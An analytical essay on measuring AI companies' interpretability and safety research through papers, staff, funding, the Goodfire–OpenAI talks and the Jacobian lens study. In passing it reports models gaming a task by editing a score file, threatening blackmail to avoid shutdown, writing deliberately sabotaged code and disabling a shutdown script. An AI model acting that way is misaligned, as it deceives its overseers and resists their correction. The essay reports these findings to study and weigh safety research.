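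None of these rules accounts for how much work a paper took. The Dallas study counts as one paper, as would a short note by one person with a laptop. Papers also appear months after the work is done, so a count that ends in July 2024 includes OpenAI research by people who had already left or were about to leave.

### How the share of safety papers can mislead

An informal tally posted online in 2026 tried to compare the share of research at three AI companies that concerns safety. A language model classified 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index by their titles. In the results, Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily while OpenAI's had risen.

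A reader soon objected that the tally had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, and listed 15 posts that appear only there. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding 15 more safety posts would raise Anthropic's share from 50% to 57%. The reader thought many others were missing too. Posts on that site were also recent enough to affect the trend.

Titles are a poor guide to a paper's topic in this field. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* does little to identify its paper as AI safety research, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* could fit papers on many topics. The tally also counted interpretability together with other safety research, so it would be weak evidence about interpretability budgets even if every title were clear.

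Another reader raised the more basic problem that developers rarely publish research that makes their frontier models more capable. If a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 20 of the others, half of its papers are about safety, although safety is only a fifth of its research. If it publishes only 5 of the capabilities projects the next year, the safety share of its papers rises to 80%, four times the safety share of its research. The company would seem to have become more committed to safety only because it published less of its other work.

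Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of scientific research that has little to do with Gemini, which makes safety look like a small share of its work. The share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety would be more informative, but calculating it requires information the companies don't release. A fall in the number of papers is just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, which could as easily reflect secrecy or a move of staff into product work as a cut in research.

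Strauss and colleagues use their counts to argue that companies study the wrong things. Only about 67 of the companies' papers, or 4%, dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The researchers single out Anthropic, which announced interpretability work to find risks inside its models while also documenting cases of people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. They say these cases have not led to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for deployed models.

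This is a reasonable complaint about what developers publish. But it has the same weakness as the other counts when used as evidence about investment, because a company may never publish how it detects fraud on its own service. The two kinds of research also overlap. For example, Google's probes for cyberattack requests protect a model that customers are using.

### Counting staff

After the companies turned her down, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate how many people at the companies work on safety. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, so the 373 make up a little over 3% of their staff.

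Glass.ai tried to count generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It still probably missed some staff, since not everyone describes their job online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

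Anthropic's objection is plausible. An engineer who spends half of each week making training safer may have a job title that doesn't mention safety, and would then not be counted. But even if Glass.ai had found only half of the safety staff, safety staff would still make up less than 7% of employees. Their share of research staff would be higher, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration.

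Olson takes the companies' refusal to give figures as a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim. The inference is weak, because AI companies keep many other things secret, including how they develop their most profitable models. A company might also refuse because its figure would look small next to that of a competitor that defines safety more broadly.

The column has no figures for interpretability, and the 2024 paper count can't be used to produce a meaningful estimate. Interpretability was 24% of the safety papers in that count, and 24% of 373 is about 90 people. But the 24% describes papers from three companies up to mid-2024, while the 373 are people at four companies in 2026, some of whom look for bugs. The calculation would also assume that an interpretability paper takes as many people as any other safety paper. Even 373 isn't a safe upper limit, because Glass.ai may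 have missed interpretability researchers whose profiles mention only machine learning.

Other estimates of safety staff circulate online, some broken down by company. One is based partly on its author's judgment of how many full-time people the companies' research agendas and output would require. Such a figure can't be used to tell whether a company gets a lot of research from a small team, because the estimate already depends on the amount of research. It is more honest to leave team sizes blank until the companies or their staff state them.

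An accurate headcount would still leave out the cost of computing. Suppose two companies each employ 20 interpretability researchers at $1 million a year each. One company gives its team 100 processors and the other gives its team 10,000, at $2 an hour per processor. Running day and night, the processors cost the first company about $1.8 million a year and the second about $175 million, so the second spends about nine times as much in total. Computing costs matter more in interpretability than in much other safety work, because training tools such as transcoders on a large model takes so much computation.

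Small teams can also achieve a lot. A core group of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which brought its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel Prize. A dozen people would be 0.3% of Google DeepMind's staff of about 4,000. Olson uses the example to show that tech companies' humanitarian projects get more attention than their staffing would suggest. The example is also a good reason not to judge an interpretability team's value by its size. Headcounts are better evidence of how companies divide their staff than of how much the smaller groups discover.

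### Goodfire's investors

Funding is easier to track at start-ups, which often announce how much they have raised. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which was 2% of the April funding round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that draws on The Information. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, and Amodei said at the time that it reflected the importance Anthropic attaches to mechanistic interpretability. The investment shows which research Anthropic wanted to be associated with, but it was far too small to fund a large research programme at Goodfire.

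The valuation is an even weaker guide to research spending. It is the price investors put on the whole company, including the sales they hope it will make, and it can rise without any more money going to research. The $150 million, by contrast, is money Goodfire can spend. If it lasted three years, it would pay for $50 million of work a year, though some of that would go to selling the product and other running costs.

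### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, The Information reported in November. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal with it.

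OpenAI didn't buy Goodfire. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. On 16 November, OpenAI instead announced the embedded assessments in which Goodfire is taking part. All the details of the talks, including the $5 billion figure, come from The Information's reporting, which other outlets repeated. It is also unclear whether the talks produced an offer that OpenAI's board would have approved.

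If the report is right, it is the best public evidence that a frontier developer other than Anthropic has considered spending heavily on interpretability. But it covers only one moment, when OpenAI had just had a serious incident and needed to explain its models' behaviour, so interpretability was worth more to it than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI may also have wanted to hire Goodfire's researchers and keep them away from rivals. The Information says the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership", and a partnership would presumably cost much less.

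Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable independent. That reason only makes sense if Goodfire's managers expect many customers. At ten times annual sales, for example, a company worth $5 billion would need to sell $500 million of interpretability a year, which would be hard with one customer. OpenAI's competitors might not have wanted to show their models' internals to a company that OpenAI owned. The managers may be too optimistic, and founders sometimes have personal reasons for not wanting to sell. Mowshowitz invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

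### Whether anyone pays for interpretability

OpenAI now uses Goodfire's researchers and software for what Goodfire calls "model forensics", which includes looking for problems that ordinary monitoring missed. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, because the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. He is glad OpenAI is getting the help either way.

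He is probably right about the kind of work, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI is paying for it. IT之家's account of the partnership doesn't mention a fee. OpenAI might be paying the full commercial price, or Goodfire might be charging little or nothing for the chance to work on frontier models and advertise that work. The agreement shows that OpenAI finds interpretability useful enough to let outsiders work on its models, but how much it would pay for that work won't be clear unless one of the companies discloses the terms.

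This market also differs from the one Amodei described, in which the buyers are industries that value explanations. A bank would buy an explanation to justify a decision to a customer or regulator, whereas OpenAI wants help finding out what is going wrong in its own training runs. A tool that works on only some problems could still save OpenAI from an expensive mistake, even if its explanations wouldn't satisfy a court. Demand from frontier developers should therefore appear earlier than demand from banks, but there are only a few such developers, and each could decide to build the tools itself.

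Work by outside specialists will make the companies' own investment even harder to measure. Apollo Research, which is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer, has disclosed that it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. Apollo's staff and Goodfire's researchers will not appear in a count of OpenAI's employees, and any papers may carry only their own organisations' names. A developer could expand its interpretability work considerably by hiring contractors, with little change in its paper count or headcount.

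## How developers differ in what they publish

How much outsiders can do with a published finding depends on which model the researchers studied and what they released with it. Anthropic mostly studies Claude, which it sells, and keeps Claude's weights private. Google DeepMind has released trained interpretability tools for Gemma, a family of models anyone can download, but Google's main commercial model is Gemini. Readers therefore learn more about a commercial model from Anthropic's work, but they can build more easily on Google DeepMind's releases.

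### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to the site, the team would previously have submitted such work to Distill, an online journal. Distill had gone on hiatus, so the team built a website where it could publish interactive articles, which it thinks benefit interpretability research a lot.

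Interactive figures suit this research. One of Anthropic's newer tools produces a ranked list of words for every token at every layer of a model, so a 50-token prompt in a 60-layer model would give 3,000 lists. A printed paper could include only a few of them, while a web page can show any list the reader selects. However, Anthropic chooses the prompts, and readers can't try their own on Claude.

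The site mixes finished papers with much rougher material. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's feed, has 55 entries up to July 2026, of which 19 are the informal *Circuits Updates*. The others include essays, exercises, software and notes labelled as preliminary. Some entries examine weaknesses in Anthropic's own methods. One from August 2025 uses a toy model to study how transcoders, the tools used in the Dallas study, can go wrong.

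The June 2026 update is a good example of the short form. A sparse autoencoder normally lists the active features separately for each token, so a 500-token answer with 50 active features per token gives a researcher 25,000 readings to look through. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would reduce the 25,000 readings to 50.

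Anthropic reported results both for and against the new features. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active new features concerned incorrect answers to such puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which set described a turn more completely, it chose the new features 77% of the time. But identifying the right turn from ten was less accurate with the new features (74%) than with the ordinary ones (95%).

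Outsiders could repeat most of this experiment because it used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a public collection of chats. An informal note about an open model like Qwen can therefore be much easier to check than a polished paper about Claude.

### Tools for open models

Two months after publishing the Dallas study, Anthropic released software that does the same kind of analysis on models with open weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a code library and an interface on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models. Users can enter a prompt, get a graph of the features that influenced the answer, and then change a feature's value to see whether the output changes, as in the California swap. Anthropic had already tried the tools on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, and it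 also posted unanalysed graphs for others to study.

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were on Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the library. For Gemma they used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, which saved a good deal of work. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, notes that the Gemma Scope paper describes the cost of training full sets of sparse autoencoders as a barrier for groups outside large labs. Google DeepMind's release helped a competitor publish a tool, and that tool made the transcoders more useful to everyone else.

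The companies' researchers have kept cooperating on this software. According to Neuronpedia, a later version supports cross-layer transcoders, the type of transcoder used in the Dallas study, and open ones are available for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire also host a two-part video course on making and reading the graphs.

A student can use these tools to test Anthropic's method, but not to establish what happens inside Claude. If the student gives Gemma the Dallas prompt and finds no Texas step, Anthropic might have been wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku, or Gemma might reach "Austin" another way. Finding a Texas step would make it more plausible that Claude has one, but only Anthropic can check.

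### A study of Claude that outsiders partly repeated

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious study with code and outside experts' comments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, looks for patterns in a model's activations that the model could put into words if asked. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech, reasoning and control, while most of its processing stays unconscious.

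The method is simple enough for outsiders to rebuild. Let *h* be the activations at one token in one layer. A tiny change in *h* alters the activations in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this effect for 1,000 pieces of text and averaged the results to get one matrix for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

To read a set of activations, they multiply *h* by *J* and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging filters out effects that occur only in one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for *J*.

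Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Partway through the network, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Like the swap of Texas for California, this is evidence that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

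A week later, *J-Space* reported a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. An older method, which leaves out the matrix *J*, showed "spider" only after layer 26. The reproduction used just one prompt, and the article's results from swapping patterns are Anthropic's. But the reproduction shows that somebody outside the company could quickly apply the lens to a different model.

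Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it answered all four as if they were about China. *J-Space* reports results for the full set of tests. Swaps at ordinary strength gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and swaps at double strength did so in 101 (53%). Swaps can clearly change several kinds of answer, but someone who read only about the four successes would expect them to work more reliably than they do.

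### Nanda's replication

Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic's, did a more thorough check. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection Anthropic published with the study, he reports that he replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a larger open model from Alibaba. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for the intermediate steps of a calculation and that the lens gives useful access to it.

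One of Nanda's results differed from Anthropic's. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first find "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general pattern for French things with one for capital cities. If it combines patterns, swapping the intermediate concept ("France") should work about as well in the middle layers as swapping the answer ("Paris"). In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better, which counts against this explanation. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

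Nanda still thinks the alternative explanation is unlikely, but the difference shows why testing a second model is useful. Claude and Qwen may organise some facts differently, or some of the original prompts may have suited the method better than others. Nanda suspects that some of the study's more detailed claims about how this working memory is organised have other explanations or won't hold for every model. He already expected to find something like it, so he needed less persuading than a sceptic would.

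Publication helped Google as well. Nanda would like to use the lens when auditing Gemini and predicts that it will be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour. The lens seems to work well with as few as 10 prompts of 128 tokens. If a model's activations at each token contained 5,000 numbers, computing it would take about 50,000 backward passes (calculations that trace an output's dependence on earlier activations), which he thinks is feasible even for a frontier model. Because the method needs so little computation, a competitor can adopt it from the published description without waiting for Anthropic to release trained tools.

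### The parts that only Anthropic can check

The results that matter most for safety are the hardest for outsiders to repeat. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. Outsiders can't examine the model's activations from this test, though they can use the lens on another model that cheats.

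In another example, set in an invented office, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail under normal conditions, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This resembles Anthropic's earlier finding, made with other internal methods, that recognising a test had improved the model's behaviour. The two findings support each other, but both come from the same company and concern the same closed model.

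Anthropic also used the lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the model's answers, even when the code looked unremarkable. Outside researchers could approximate this test fairly well by training an open model in the same way. This replication would be valuable because they would know what fault they had planted and could count how often the lens missed it.

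Such a test would help measure the lens's limits. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Nanda expects many false alarms and wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help with any given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability method is reliable enough to do better.

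Gurnee and colleagues also published a training method that changes what the lens shows. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted tasks too, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Suppressing the new patterns removed most of the improvement, so in this experiment the patterns helped cause it. As with training on probes, a careless developer might still end up with reassuring words in the lens and a model that was little safer. Because the training method was published together with the lens, outsiders know to look for this problem.

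### Invited comments instead of peer review

The outside commentary on Anthropic's study served some of the purposes of peer review. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the study, discussed the study with Anthropic in late May and early June. Anthropic revised its draft during that time, partly in response to their questions.

For example, the study estimated that the model's "workspace" could hold about 25 concepts at once, far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were overlapping words for the same thing. Further analysis found only one or two coherent ideas in a typical layer and about six in total. They also asked whether an idea enters the workspace all at once, as it seems to in the brain. In new tests with ambiguous evidence, early layers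 represented the ambiguity, while later ones quickly settled on a single interpretation.

Anthropic made these substantial improvements within weeks. Academic review often takes months, and by then a company may have replaced the model it studied. Anthropic also published the comments with the reviewers' names, whereas many journals keep reviews private. Readers can therefore see that researchers from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI, considered the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

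But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could stop it from publishing. Dehaene and Naccache called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They may well be right, but they had a reason to welcome the finding, because it supports their own theory. A journal editor could have sent the paper to someone who rejects that theory, and could have refused to publish it until Anthropic answered the objections. Nanda's comments are better evidence in this respect, because he leads a rival team and ran his own experiments.

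Barez and colleagues print references to peer-reviewed work and books in orange, and everything else, including preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts, in green. They warn readers not to assume that green work is worse, since some of it comes from leading organisations and may have gone through substantial internal review. They still advise caution because it has not had a formal outside review.

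This convention is sensible, but the colour doesn't show whether anyone could repeat the experiment. Reviewers usually judge a paper from its text, and they can't rerun tests on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access. A study of Claude could therefore pass peer review and appear in orange even if it were impossible to repeat. Several groups could also reproduce the results of a blog post about Qwen without changing its green label. For research on closed models, knowing which model the researchers used and whether anyone has repeated the work is often more useful than knowing where it appeared.

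Peer review would still help with other problems, such as weak validation. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible instead of testing the methods rigorously. Words such as "manipulation" and "secretly" are especially tempting evidence because they make a good story. Even without access to a model's weights, a sceptical reviewer could ask how often the same words appear when the model is behaving well.

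### Google DeepMind's releases and its embargo

Google DeepMind's most useful release for other researchers is probably Gemma Scope, a collection of trained tools for studying the Gemma models. Neuronpedia has since added a second version, Gemma Scope 2. Because both the models and the tools are open, outside groups can use them to repeat experiments or look for faults in the tools. These groups still depend on Google to learn what happens inside Gemini.

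The team has also published research whose main result was negative, such as the March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues on sparse autoencoders. Such reports can keep other groups from spending months on the same disappointing method. They are rare in most fields because a failed method attracts less attention than a new one.

Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Former staff told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside rival models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and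 competitive interests.

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that staff could not publish papers that revealed secrets about Gemini. In Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's secrets explains that decision less well, though Google may have wanted to avoid a public exchange of criticism.

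It isn't clear whether the rules affected interpretability, which neither Investing.com nor The Next Web mentions. A new tool for Gemma would reveal little about Gemini, and the negative results on sparse autoencoders concerned a method, not a Google product. A detailed study of Gemini's circuits would be much more likely to cause trouble, because rivals could learn from it how Google had designed or trained the model.

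Google DeepMind has still published some unflattering research on Gemini since then. Its researchers described how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. They also reported that both their probes and Gemini itself missed many disguised requests for help with cyberattacks.

However, the company may have delayed these papers. A study finished in June and held until December looks the same to readers as one finished in December. Six months is also long enough for the company to release a new model, so the findings might describe one that few customers still use. Outsiders also can't see studies that were never approved. The public evidence is consistent with rules that didn't affect interpretability research, or with rules that delayed some papers and stopped a few.

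The rules could matter more as methods like the Jacobian lens spread. If Nanda's team uses the lens to audit Gemini, it may learn things that are both useful for safety and commercially sensitive. The team could publish an improvement to the lens, demonstrated on Gemma or Qwen, and keep its findings about Gemini private. That would help other researchers, but people who use Gemini would learn very little about it.

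### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI has published interpretability research less regularly. In 2023 it released work on using one language model to explain the neurons of another. It later published work on sparse autoencoders, on "persona" features linked to the character a model adopts, and, in 2025, on sparse circuits.

An open model can remain useful for years. The 2023 project used GPT-2 XL, which anyone can download, so Cammarata could reassess the same neurons three years later by a different standard. Other researchers can also examine them and decide which standard makes more sense. They could not do this with a closed model that its developer had withdrawn.

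Gao, Rajaram and colleagues built small models for their 2025 study, so the circuits they describe don't come from a model that OpenAI sells. Other researchers can still learn a lot from the method, because small models take little compute to train. Neuronpedia's updates have covered weight-sparse transformers and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. To learn about OpenAI's newest products, the public depends more on safety documents and on the assessors now working inside the company, whose contracts limit what they can publish.

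Goodfire, which doesn't sell a general-purpose chatbot, published its neuron study on its own site in November 2026, with a PDF and an online atlas of neurons. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which independent researchers can also examine. Its first author, Curt Tigges, led the science at the group behind Neuronpedia when that group worked with Anthropic on the circuit-tracing tools.

Tigges and colleagues describe what they would have seen if neurons were a poor way to study networks. Individual neurons might rarely have played an identifiable role, the texts that activated each one most strongly might have been too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when the neurons would activate. Listing these outcomes makes the claims easier to test, but it isn't the same as registering predictions before an experiment. Goodfire also has a commercial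 interest in showing that its customers' models are readable.

### How open weights let others do the work

A company can contribute to interpretability without writing a paper about it, because other researchers can study its models. Anthropic's work on turn-averaged autoencoders, Nanda's replication and Goodfire's neuron study all used Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B was one of the first models that Anthropic tried with its public circuit-tracing tools. Alibaba and Meta paid for none of this research and can read the findings like anyone else.

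This arrangement suits a developer that already releases its weights. Anthropic's business depends on keeping Claude's weights private, so releasing them only for interpretability research would cost it far more. The researchers also depend on developers continuing to release models. If Alibaba stopped releasing strong ones, some of this work would have to use weaker or older models, and its results would be less informative about frontier models.

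The table compares seven of these studies. Each has reported at least one weakness of its method, whichever company published it.

| Study | Where it appeared | Model studied | Does the publisher sell that model? | A weakness it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt (Anthropic, 2025) | Own site | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Jacobian lens (Anthropic, 2026) | Own site, with invited comments | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Basic version finds only single-token concepts |
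| Turn-averaged autoencoder (Anthropic, 2026) | Short update on own site | Qwen-2.5-7B | No | Less able to tell turns apart |
| Harmful-request detectors (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Online post | Gemma 2 9B | No, it is an open model | Autoencoders did worse than a simple probe |
| Cyberattack probes (Google DeepMind, 2026) | Paper | Gemini | Yes | Over 40% of disguised attacks missed |
| Sparse circuits (OpenAI, 2025) | Paper | Small models built for the study | No | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
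| Neurons (Goodfire, 2026) | Own site | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | Some neurons have several unrelated meanings |

Only three of the seven studies examined a model that the publisher sells, and outsiders can't rerun any of those three on the same model because companies keep the weights private for commercial reasons. Readers can either trust a company about its own product or check the result on a model that may work differently.

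### What disclosure could add

Disclosure rules could reduce that difficulty if they required developers to report which tools they had used on each released version and what they had found. If a law required a developer only to describe its safety practices, Anthropic could truthfully say that it uses sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and Google that it uses probes. Customers still wouldn't know whether either company had used these tools on the version now on sale, or what it had found.

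A more useful rule would require the developer to identify the snapshot it examined, say which problems it looked for and report the results, including searches that found nothing. Anthropic's system cards already include some of this information. Identifying the snapshot matters because an internal audit of an early one may miss a fault that later training introduces. A developer could publish this information without releasing the weights or explaining how it trained the model.

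The rule would also need to cover findings that a company has good reason to withhold. An assessor with access to the model could read the full report, confirm that the public version describes it fairly, and say how much is missing. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research already does part of this, since Apollo may tell readers how removals affect its conclusions. A similar arrangement for interpretability would let the public know that a company had found something inside its model even when the company could not safely publish the details.
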